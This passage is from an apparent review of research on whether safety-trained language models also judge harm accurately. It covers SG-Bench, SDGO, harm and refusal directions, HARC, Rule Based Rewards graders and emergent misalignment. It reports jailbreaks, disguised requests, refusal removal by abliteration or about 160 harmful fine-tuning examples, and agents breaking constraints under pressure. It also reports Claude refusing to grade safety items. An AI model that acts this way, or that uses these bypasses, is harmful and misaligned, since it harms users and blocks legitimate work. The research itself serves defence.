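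### Limits of the test

The thirteen models are a small sample, and they are not independent. Four belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and three to Meta's Llama family, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. The harmlessness scores also depend on Llama Guard 7B, another Meta model, although three other referees ranked a subset of six models in the same order.

The answers may have been too easy to tell apart. The harmless ones were refusals and the harmful ones began by agreeing to help, so a judge could do well by looking for an apology. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test, adding an apology to an answer swayed GPT-4 Turbo most, but it also gave the answer a net advantage of 67 percentage points with Claude 3 Haiku and 48 with Llama 3 8B. Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo could have earned part of their high SG-Bench scores by favoring apologies. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a different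 advantage, since it had written the harmless answers it judged.

Mou and colleagues report only total labelling errors, without separating missed harmful answers from wrongly flagged harmless ones. Very different judges can have the same total error rate. If half the answers in a test were harmful, a judge that flagged 15% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones would mislabel 43% overall, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.3. A judge that flagged 57% of the harmful answers and 43% of the harmless ones would also mislabel 43%, but its sensitivity would be only 0.35. The published rates therefore can't show whether the safer models were better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones or just had flagging thresholds that suited the test.

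The choosing task largely avoids this problem, because picking the safer of two answers does not require a threshold. If safer models were more sensitive to harm, they should have done better here, but performance had a slightly negative correlation with resistance to jailbreaks. But refusals and a preference for the first or second answer could have hidden a real difference.

### Newer tests of agents

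More recent studies that put the same models in both roles mostly concern agents, and the models judge actions rather than text. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, showed nine models 328 records of agents taking risky actions and asked whether each was risky. They then placed the models in the same situations, just before the risky step, and had another model rate the safety of what the tested models did next.

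The nine models recognised between 60% and 88% of the risks but acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. The two rates have a rank correlation of about −0.2, which is far from significant. GPT-4 recognised the fewest risks but acted safely more often than every model except Claude 3 Opus. However, all 328 records were risky, so the test measured only recall, and a model that called every record risky would have got a perfect score as a judge.

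*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using 300 pairs of situations, one safe and one unsafe, that differed in a single fact, such as whether a policy allowed an agent to upload a file. Six models first judged whether to allow or block the proposed action. Each model's score was the share of unsafe actions it blocked minus the share of safe ones it blocked, so blocking everything would earn zero. The models then chose what to do themselves, and Chen and colleagues calculated how much the same fact changed their choice.

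The six models' rankings on these two scores have a correlation of 0.60. This is more encouraging for the assumption, but with only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant. Qwen3.8 27B came first on both scores and MiniMax-M3 second on both. GLM-4.7-Flash was the third-best judge, blocking 59.4% of unsafe actions and only 0.6% of safe ones. But it chose the unsafe action itself in 98.3% of cases, and its choices responded least to the safety facts.

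Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.47 across 24 combinations of model and type of fact. This figure partly reflects how easy each type was, since violations of explicit rules were easy for every model to judge. The effect of pooling is clearer in a version where the models could only take the proposed action or stop. In that version, the correlation with judging was 0.82 across the 24 combinations but only 0.54 across the six models.

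Results from 2024 may also be a poor guide to how current models judge. In SG-Bench, reasoning before answering increased the labelling errors of 12 of the 13 models. In *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, reasoning made judgements more accurate. It raised the share of harmful tasks in which models said to stop from 62–73% to 90–97%, and lowered the share of matched harmless tasks in which they said to stop from 38–44% to 9–15%.

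### Newer evidence on harmful text

No adequate newer study appears to test a group of models on both answering harmful requests and grading the same labelled answers. *SDGO* (2025) compares how individual models answer harmful requests with how they classify them, but it does not address whether safer models judge better than less safe ones.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both models and judges, but no model took both roles. Four large models answered 9,415 harmful or disguised requests in Chinese, and seven fine-tuned classifiers then judged the answers. The four models gave unsafe answers to 11% to 28% of the requests, and DeepSeek V3.2 was one of the two less safe models.

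DeepSeek V3.2 has nevertheless done very well as a judge elsewhere. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used it to label answers as safe or harmful and checked it against 624 answers labelled by the researchers. It missed 3 of the 366 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 6 of the 258 safe ones, for an accuracy of 98.6% and a d′ of about 4.4. A model with a relatively poor safety record can therefore judge harm accurately, at least with detailed instructions on what counts as harmful. But the two studies used different requests and standards of harm, and the safer models in the Chinese study were not tested on those 624 answers and might have done just as well or better.

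## Can a model recognise harm and still produce it?

A model can label a request harmful and then fulfil it, and some models do this most of the time when the request is disguised. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on 500 disguised harmful requests. They gave each model every request twice, once to answer and once to judge whether it was harmful. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B identified 100% of the requests as harmful but answered only 21% of them safely. Almost all of the models had a large generation-discrimination gap, the difference between how well a model recognises harm and how safely it answers.

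The 100% measures only recall, because every request in the test was harmful. A model that called everything harmful would have scored the same. The instructions also encouraged a low threshold by asking whether a request contained "any potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal, or harmful content". *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model on five collections that mixed harmful and harmless requests, and the model's average F1 was 0.85.

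Ding and colleagues looked more closely at two smaller models, using 480 harmful requests and four kinds of disguise:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 34% | 81% |
| Called the request harmful, answered harmfully | 21% | 62% |
| Called the request harmless, answered safely | 15% | 6% |
| Total mismatch | 36% | 68% |

These rates imply that each model recognised about three-quarters of the requests as harmful, although Qwen gave more than twice as many harmful answers as Llama. In a second test, on another collection of requests, Llama was again safer and also recognised about 16 percentage points more of the requests as harmful. Neither test included harmless requests. On the collections in *Prefix Probing*, which mixed harmful and harmless requests, the two models had almost identical F1 scores, 0.829 for Llama and 0.832 for Qwen. So two models can recognise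 harm about equally well and still differ greatly in how often they produce it.

### Why SG-Bench pointed the other way

In SG-Bench, all 13 models made more errors when labelling answers than when responding to plain harmful requests. This seems to contradict the results from Ding and colleagues, but their test favoured labelling, while SG-Bench's favoured answering. Safety training prepares models for plain harmful requests, which made them easy to answer safely. When Mou and colleagues used jailbreaks instead, only seven of the 13 models did worse at labelling than at answering.

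The judging tasks also differed. *SDGO* had models judge whether a request was harmful, while SG-Bench had them judge an answer. Half of SG-Bench's answers were harmless, so a model that flagged too readily scored lower, which was not the case in *SDGO*.

The gap can be small when requests are not disguised. Yang, Guo and colleagues took harmful prompts from OpenAI's published moderation dataset, asked models whether each was unsafe, and then let the same models answer normally. Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 8B recognised the harm and still gave a harmful answer in only about 5% of cases. With disguised requests, Qwen2.5 72B did so in 79% of cases. The prompts and graders also differed, so disguise may not explain the whole difference.

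Whether a model helps with harm it recognises also depends on the subject of the request. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) wrote 140 scenarios about seven kinds of wrongdoing and put each to five open models in two forms, one asking them to identify the harm and the other asking for help with it. The models identified the harm and still gave substantial help in 4% of human trafficking cases and 79% of surveillance cases. Five commercial models helped far less often, though Bugaud reached them through a product that may have had its own filters. Science fraud and surveillance were again the worst areas on average.

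These figures probably overstate how well the models recognise harm unprompted, because one form of each scenario told them there was harm to find. A model that can explain, when asked, what is wrong with a surveillance system might not notice the problem when a user asks it to design one.

Agents can also recognise their own violations afterwards. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets, then asked each model to judge the runs in which it had misbehaved. GPT-5.5 judged 14 of its 17 bad runs unethical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 31 of its 35 unethical. Models that misbehaved less were not better at recognising their violations. Grok 4.20 had the most bad runs, 49, and recognised 46 of them, while Llama 4 Maverick had only 12 and recognised 8. Across the ten models with any bad runs,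 the rank correlation between behaving well and recognising violations was about −0.2, indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.7 had no bad runs to judge. The test measured only recall, the share of bad runs a model recognised, and each model judged different runs.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

How can a model recognise harm without acting on it? Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, propose that a model represents the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it in different ways. As a model reads text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, known as activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful and harmless requests tend to land in different regions, the line from the centre of one region to the centre of the other gives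 a direction:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ is the average activation for harmful requests and μ₀ is the average for harmless ones. Dividing their difference by its length leaves only the direction.

Chat software adds a few markers after the user's last word to show that the model should reply, and removing them makes some models refuse much less. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared models' activations at the end of the request with those after the markers. The informative cases were the models' mistakes, where they had accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests, but after the markers they were close to those for accepted harmless requests. Activations at the first position therefore seemed to reflect whether the request was harmful, and those at the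 second what the model was about to do. In Llama 2, the directions found at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, which means they were nearly at right angles.

Zhao and colleagues then steered the models by adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to their activations. Either one could make a model refuse a harmless request. To tell the two effects apart, they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request about making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". In another of their examples, a request about making a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

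The result for the harmfulness direction is good evidence that it affects a model's verdicts. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the answer for a harmless request and a word that models use when they refuse. Adding the refusal direction might make "No" more likely even if it doesn't change the model's judgement. When the paper was discussed on the online forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the direction might work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words.

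The low similarity between the directions is also weaker evidence for separate signals than it seems. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared a refusal direction with a harm direction extracted by a different method and found them about 73 degrees apart. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on the activations used to find the other. Two directions can therefore point different ways and carry much of the same information, so the steering experiments are better evidence for separate signals than the angle is.

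When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing, but their internal harmfulness signal hardly changed. Similarly, Llorente-Saguer found that small models from four families still separated harmful from harmless requests after their refusal mechanism was removed. They did so about as well as the ordinary versions, with AUC within 0.003.

Zhao and colleagues used the surviving signal to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by whether its activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. Latent Guard correctly flagged 75% of the harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that Latent Guard's overall performance was comparable to Llama Guard 3's or better. So a model's activations can contain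 enough information to flag a harmful request even when the model complies with it.

That information does not always reach the refusal mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo's internal activity between matched pairs of requests to see which parts affected its behaviour. Swapping more dimensions of the activity related to morality changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after one dimension, the one for harm. If refusal depends on such a narrow signal, a model could judge a request to be wrong for broader moral reasons and still help with it, as may happen in Bugaud's surveillance scenarios. But this test used only 42 pairs and one model, and a related check suggested that Llama's refusals draw on broader moral information.

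The harm signal can also change while a model works out its answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied s1.1-7B, a model whose extra training in mathematical reasoning had made it more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Its activations indicated harm early in its reasoning about one such request, but that signal weakened as the reasoning moved towards complying. In a case like this, the model would not be acting against its current assessment, though it might still judge the same request harmful if asked separately.

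### Joining the two signals

If harmful answers come from a weak connection between recognising harm and refusing, strengthening that connection should make a model safer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first measured the harm and refusal signals under three kinds of attack. In Llama, one attack suppressed only the refusal signal, another suppressed only the harm signal, and the third suppressed both.

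Chua and colleagues then measured the same signals in the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. The harm signal was now strong under the first two attacks and moderate under the last. A model can therefore fail to detect harm in a request but detect it in the answer it is writing, when it is too late to change the response. For the same reason, a finished answer may be easier to judge than a disguised request. But the researchers found the harm signal by comparing harmful answers with answers to ordinary requests, so it could partly reflect the subject matter rather than harm.

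Their training method penalises a model when its activations for a harmful request do not point far enough in both directions:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the activations and each direction, and m is the target. The penalty falls to zero once both similarities reach m. For harmless requests, the penalty applies when either similarity is above zero. Chua and colleagues also applied these penalties to the model's replies, trained the model on written refusals, and added a term that kept its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

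The table compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful and harmless examples. For d′ and c, a hit is an attack that the model withstood, and a false alarm is a harmless request that it refused.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers under attack | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 1.7 | −0.1 |
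| | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning mostly lowered the threshold for refusing. The models withstood more attacks but also refused far more harmless requests, and d′ hardly changed. HARC made refusals much more selective. These results measure refusals, not judgments of harm. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different test sets, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. HARC included a term that protected answers to harmless requests, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked, and this could explain some of its advantage.

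Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens a model's existing recognition of harm but does not create it, so the method depends on that signal being present. After training, the attack that suppressed both signals still succeeded 29% of the time against Llama and 34% against Qwen. Someone who can retrain the model also needs only about 160 harmful examples to break the connection.

### Rewarding a model for acting on its verdicts

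Ding and colleagues tried to close the gap without touching any internal directions. Their method, also called SDGO, has a model answer requests, judge both the requests and its own answers, and learn from those verdicts:

| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −0.5 |

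On its own, this reward would favour a model that refused everything. The model therefore also judges whether each answer is appropriate, and the reward for a harmless but inappropriate answer changes sign. Refusing a harmful request counts as appropriate, but refusing a harmless one without good reason does not, so it scores −0.5.

The model writes eight answers to each request, and the training compares each reward with the others in its group:

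advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative advantage become less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation means that if the verdict on the request is the same for all eight answers, rewards of 1 and −1 have the same effect as rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. In that case, the verdict matters mainly because it determines whether refusing or helping counts as appropriate.

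After three rounds of training, each with 2,000 harmful and harmless requests, neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Qwen2.5 7B gave any harmful answers in the main test. The total mismatch between verdicts and answers fell from 36% to 0% for Llama and from 68% to 1% for Qwen. Refusals of harmless requests with alarming wording rose slightly, from 6% to 10% for Llama and from 2% to 6% for Qwen.

### Are the roles linked, or can training only link them?

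The success of SDGO shows that a model's verdicts contain enough information to train it to answer more safely, but not that the verdicts guided its answers before that training. Qwen's original 68% mismatch suggests that they often did not. When Ding and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same models on answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without using the models' own verdicts, the mismatch fell to 4% for Llama and 6% for Qwen.

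That comparison also provides some evidence that a model's harmlessness is linked to how well it judges harm. The published rates imply that fine-tuning on Claude's answers raised the share of harmful requests that the models recognised from about three-quarters to at least 98%, even though it trained them to answer requests, not to classify them. But the test included no harmless requests, and the same fine-tuning raised Qwen's refusals of harmless but alarming requests from 2% to 17%. The models may have become more likely to call requests harmful without getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

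Training in the other direction, from recognising harm to answering harmlessly, carried over much less. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 2,520 examples of classifying harmful prompts. Its rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 46%, and the share of requests that it recognised as harmful but answered harmfully rose slightly, from 28% to 30%. The same training after SDGO reduced harmful answers from 3% to 0%. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that SDGO had joined the two abilities, so that improving one improved the other. This is weak support, because the rate could fall by only three percentage points. The original model's result is also weak evidence that the abilities were separate before SDGO, because the training had raised its recognition of harmful requests by only about ten points.

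Steering gives better evidence that some link between recognising harm and refusing exists before any special training. Zhao and colleagues made a model refuse a harmless request by adding the harmfulness direction. The link seems to depend on particular parts of the model. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) found that without the components carrying the refusal signal, even a very large increase in the harm signal did not produce a refusal.

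The method that *Prefix Probing* is named after also suggests a link between recognising harm and refusing. It measures how likely a model is to begin its reply with words of refusal and subtracts how likely it is to begin with words of agreement, without asking for a verdict. In eight models, this score detected harmful requests with an F1 between 92% and 102% of what the same model achieved when asked directly. A model's inclination to refuse can therefore indicate harm nearly as well as its verdict, even if that inclination is often too weak to prevent a harmful answer. The method worked best with openings that a search had selected for separating harmful from harmless requests, and some of these were odd fragments of text. With openings written by people, it worked about as well for Qwen2.5 72B but failed for Qwen3 8B.

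Training after pretraining appears to determine much of how strongly a model's recognition of harm affects its behaviour. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally after pretraining, and that instruction-tuned versions turn this distinction into refusal more strongly and more selectively. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) had models judge a moral dilemma and act on it in separate conversations, and also concluded that training after pretraining determines whether they act on their own judgement.

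## What does safety training do to a model's grading?

The cleanest test would be to train one model with and without safety data and have both versions grade the same labelled answers. OpenAI appears to have made a similar comparison in 2024 for a training method called Rule Based Rewards. It chose a grader without safety training and explained why, but published no figures. Other studies compare safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones, or make a safe model harmful and then ask it to rate answers. These studies give better evidence about how readily models flag harm than about how well they recognise it.

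### OpenAI's helpful-only grader

Mu and colleagues wanted to train a model to follow a detailed policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Under this policy, the model should refuse some requests briefly, but it should respond to a request for self-harm methods with a sympathetic refusal. It may be expected to help with a request to classify hateful text, because the user isn't asking it to write any.

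In Mu and colleagues' experience, language models grade more accurately when they answer one narrow question than when they rate an answer against a whole policy. They therefore divided the policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, called propositions, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's values. Asking about these features separately may also keep a model from rating an answer as safe just because it apologises, an error that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in other judges.

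To grade an answer, a language model reads it along with the user's request, a description of the policy and a few worked examples. It may reply only "yes" or "no" to each proposition. The method ignores the reply itself and uses the probabilities that the model gives to those two words to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. Multiplying the estimates for related propositions, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the probability that the answer belongs to a class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". An ideal refusal, for example, declines the request without judging the user. All these probabilities then enter the reward for training:

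R = R_help + Σ wᵢφᵢ

R_help is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model, each φᵢ is one of the probabilities, and wᵢ is its weight. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on synthetic answers so that, among answers to the same request, those that followed the policy better would receive a higher total reward.

The grader was a helpful-only model. Mu and colleagues write that it "showed higher precision when labeling disallowed content", presumably compared with a safety-trained model. The helpful-only model may have recognised harm better, or it may just have been more lenient, like judge Q in the invented example. Without both graders' recall, we can't tell which explanation is right.

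A difference in threshold alone would have been easy to correct. When Mu and colleagues evaluated finished models, they converted the grader's probabilities into verdicts with a cut-off for each proposition, chosen using answers they had labelled themselves. A stricter grader might have needed only a higher cut-off.

They do give figures for graders of different sizes:

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy on propositions |
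|---|---|---|
| Extra small | about 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | about 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | about 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest grader did worse than random guessing on yes-or-no questions, while the largest, a model of about GPT-4's size, was right more than 90% of the time. Mu and colleagues used helpful-only graders, so this gap of 50 percentage points probably reflects general capability. The exact figures are less certain because the researchers measured accuracy on the same 518 labelled answers they had used to improve the grading instructions by hand. The graders would probably do somewhat worse on new answers. If the researchers worked mainly with the largest grader while improving the instructions, the comparison would also favour that grader.

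Models trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones, but they refused more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues suggest that a weak grader mostly rewards refusal.

The method worked well with the largest grader. In a human evaluation, the resulting model produced unsafe content in 2.7% of cases and wrongly refused 3.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety labels produced no unsafe content but wrongly refused 15.3% of harmless requests. The helpful-only baseline wrongly refused 1.9% but produced unsafe content in 6.4% of cases.

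That baseline gave far more unsafe answers to unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Three automated judges rated 14% to 31% of its answers unsafe, compared with 4% to 5% for the model trained with Rule Based Rewards. The grader was a different model, from an earlier stage of the same kind of helpful-only training as the baseline. So, as in Constitutional AI, a model with no safety training could grade well enough to make another model much safer. This doesn't show that a safety-trained grader would have done worse.

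### Safety-trained and uncensored models

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, by Selvaganapathy and Nasim, found that heavily safety-trained models judged hate speech more accurately than "uncensored" models, which had little such training. By a strict measure of accuracy, the safety-trained models scored 69.0% and the uncensored ones 64.1%. The safety-trained models also changed their verdicts less when told to adopt political personas. An earlier version of the paper gave the safety-trained models 78.7%, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

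This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's experience, because a stricter judge can gain accuracy while losing precision if the test contains many harmful items. The comparison also involved deployed models, which can differ in much more than safety training.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of how safety training affects usefulness in different languages, explains why this problem is hard to avoid. Developers don't publish their safety training data, so outsiders can't be sure that a separately trained "unaligned" model differs from the aligned one only in lacking that data. The researchers instead took finished models and reversed their safety training. This keeps the rest of the training the same, but they acknowledge it may slightly affect other abilities. They would prefer to train each model from scratch, with and without the safety data.

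*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* also altered finished models to make them refuse less. The researchers gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests to ten models and their altered versions. Several judges then labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and the researchers used ChatGPT-5 as the outside reference.

Some judges counted too many refusals. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 labelled as attempts to help. Qwen3 also labelled almost all answers as refusals where ChatGPT-5 did not. Several judges counted too few refusals when the answers came from altered models.

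The study concludes that models do not reliably recognise their own refusals after the alteration. But in its published comparison, only unaltered models act as judges, while altered models only write answers. The results therefore show that altered models' answers can be harder to judge, but not whether the alteration makes a model a worse judge. The judges were also looking for refusals, not harm.

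In a small human check, two people labelled all 20 models' answers to ten of the requests, 200 answers in total, and agreed on 195. The number of refusals ChatGPT-5 counted per model had a correlation of about 0.98 with the human count, compared with about 0.79 for GLM-4 and about 0.75 for a simple phrase search. The correlation for GPT-oss was negative. A judge that missed one refusal and wrongly counted another for the same model would still get the same total, so these correlations may overstate agreement on individual answers.

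Llorente-Saguer found that a model's activations still separate harmful from harmless requests without the refusal mechanism. This finding is more directly relevant to the question, but it concerns internal signals, not a judge's verdicts.

### Models trained to give harmful advice

Training can also make a safe model harmful, which allows the reverse comparison. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. They made six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B by fine-tuning it on insecure code or on bad advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law or security. All six started from the same model and went through the same procedure, so comparing them controls for more differences than comparing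 commercial products does.

The researchers asked each version 350 questions about dangerous activities, stereotypes and sensitive social issues. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 for harmless to 5 for severely harmful. The most harmful of ten answers scored above 3 on between 65% and 97% of the questions, depending on the version.

Each version then predicted the score of its own answer. In one test it predicted before answering, when it had seen only the question, and in the other it predicted after seeing its finished answer. The researchers subtracted the actual score from the prediction, so a positive number meant that the model had overestimated the harm. All the versions overestimated the harm of their harmless answers and underestimated the harm of their harmful ones, and seeing the answer helped only modestly.

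They made the same errors when they rated answers by the other versions. The version trained on risky financial advice was especially far off, typically giving a score of about 3 to answers that GPT-4o mini had scored 1.

These errors may reflect regression to the mean rather than a loss of judgement. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would overrate the harmless answers by two points and underrate the most harmful ones by two points, regardless of how harmful its own answers were. A judge with very noisy scores will show a weaker form of the same pattern. Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also had no original Qwen for comparison, because all six raters of other models' answers had gone through harmful fine-tuning. The reference scores came from GPT-4o mini, not from people.

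Another of their tests suggests that at least some of the harmful models could still tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The researchers showed each model its own answer beside an alternative of opposite harmfulness and asked which it was more likely to have written. The version trained on insecure code chose the harmless answer in 97% of cases when that answer was its own, and in 86% when its own answer was the harmful one. It was poor at recognising its own work, but it could hardly have favoured harmless answers so consistently without detecting the difference. Llama 3.1 70B, given the same fine-tuning, chose the harmless answer less often, in 88% and 75% of cases respectively.

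The task may have been easy, because the original Qwen wrote the alternatives under instructions to be either responsible or blunt and harmful. Still, the result suggests that the poor scores on the five-point scale were partly due to poor use of the scale.

The models' descriptions of themselves varied much more than their ratings. When the researchers described a well-behaved AI system and a badly behaved one, the versions trained on finance, medicine and sports identified with the bad one in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security and law always identified with the good one, although the security version gave the most harmful answers. Both groups made similar errors when predicting scores, so whether a model considered itself harmful did not predict how it rated harm.

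### Does safety training make judges stricter?

If safety training lowers a model's threshold for calling something harmful, the safer of two models should flag more of the same answers. Mou and colleagues provide some evidence for this in SG-Bench. For six of the models, they had three general chat models act as referees and regrade the jailbreak answers that Llama Guard had graded. The table gives the percentage of answers each referee called harmful.

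| Model that wrote the answers | Llama Guard | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.5 | 13.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 38.7 | 29.8 |
| InternLM2 7B | 30.3 | 32.4 | 41.2 | 45.1 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 34.8 | 36.4 | 41.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 37.9 | 49.1 | 53.1 | 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9 | 61.3 | 64.9 | 70.5 |
| Average | 28.7 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 48.3 |

Claude 3 flagged 48% of the answers on average, while Llama Guard flagged 29%. Mou and colleagues link Claude's strictness to its reputation as the most harmless model, and it was the hardest of the three chat models to jailbreak. But GPT-3.5, the easiest to jailbreak, flagged almost as many answers as Claude and ten percentage points more than GPT-4.

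All four referees ranked the six models in the same order, which may seem to show that they were all accurate. It shows less than that. If a share π of a model's answers is harmful, a referee with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F will flag

πH + (1 − π)F

of them. As long as H is larger than F and both stay the same for every model, this share rises with π. A very strict referee and a very lenient one will then produce the same ranking, and so will a sensitive one and one that is barely better than chance. The table shows how strict the referees were, but without human labels it cannot show which was the most accurate.

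The stricter referees also didn't raise every model's rate by the same amount. GPT-4 and Llama Guard differed by no more than three points on four models, but by 11 points on Qwen1.5 7B and 17 on Mistral 7B. Perhaps those two models wrote more borderline answers, which a small difference in threshold would affect most. The six models' rates were far enough apart that these differences didn't change the ranking. Models with similar rates could easily swap ranks, as happened when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own answers and GLM-5's under different instructions.

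Comparisons with labelled data show that models can make serious errors by being too strict or too lenient. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three models as annotators of political and social text. Zephyr labelled 72.9% of offensive items as benign but wrongly flagged only 3.1% of benign ones. Its sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 1.3 and its threshold (c) about 1.2, making it even more lenient than judge Q. Mistral made the opposite error on hate speech, flagging 60.4% of items that were not hateful, and Qwen also flagged too much. None of the four instruction changes tested, which included a safety framing and a request to reason step by step, worked for all three models.

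*Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) examined whether the caution that makes chat models refuse harmless requests also affects how they label implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred indirectly. It found that Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo too often labelled benign text as hateful. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as well as dedicated moderation services, and found that what counted as hate speech depended largely on the system used.

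Safety training is one possible cause of these differences, but the models also differ in size, data and general ability. There is strong evidence that judges have different thresholds, but only weak evidence that safer models consistently have lower ones.

### Judges that decline to grade

Safety measures can also prevent a model from giving a verdict. While testing a small Brazilian Portuguese model in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used Claude to score six models' answers on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality with a small safety category. Claude declined to score two of the six safety items whatever the answer said, even when a model had politely refused the harmful request.

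The researchers had not noticed the missing scores because the API returns such a refusal as a normal response rather than an error, and their software averaged the scores that remained. They searched their earlier results and found the same scores missing in all eight of the project's previous reports. Each safety average had come from four items instead of six.

The same two items were missing for every model, so the omission probably didn't favour any of them. But the averages no longer covered the requests that Claude's safeguards treated as most sensitive, where differences between models might matter most. Four items are also far too few to distinguish the new model's score of 9.00 from the closest other model's 9.75.

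The distortion would be worse if a judge declined to grade only when the answer itself was harmful. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are harmful and the judge declines to grade ten of them. If it grades the rest perfectly and the researchers drop the missing verdicts, the measured attack success rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%, instead of 20%. A more harmful model would have more of its harmful answers left out of the count.

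Researchers can avoid this error by counting refusals as wrong verdicts, as Mou and colleagues did in SG-Bench, but that can make a cautious model such as Llama 2 13B look worse at recognising harm than it is.

In the Brazilian case, the refusals came from a safety layer in Claude's API, so they are evidence about Anthropic's safeguards as a whole and only indirectly about the effects of safety training. Llama 2's refusals, which Mou and colleagues attribute to over-alignment, are better evidence that safety training itself can interfere with grading.

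### Judges that keep to their own policy

Many users of safety judges need their own policy. A newspaper, for example, may want to allow descriptions of violence that a children's service would block. Users usually write the policy into the judge's instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges follow such instructions. Ten were general chat models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were fine-tuned for safety.

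Their main test used 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Human annotators had recorded which sensitive topic, if any, each prompt mentioned, and whether the mention was informative or more serious, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any policy based on those two facts. Under the ordinary policy, for example, a neutral statement about discrimination is safe, but text that supports a hateful ideology is not.

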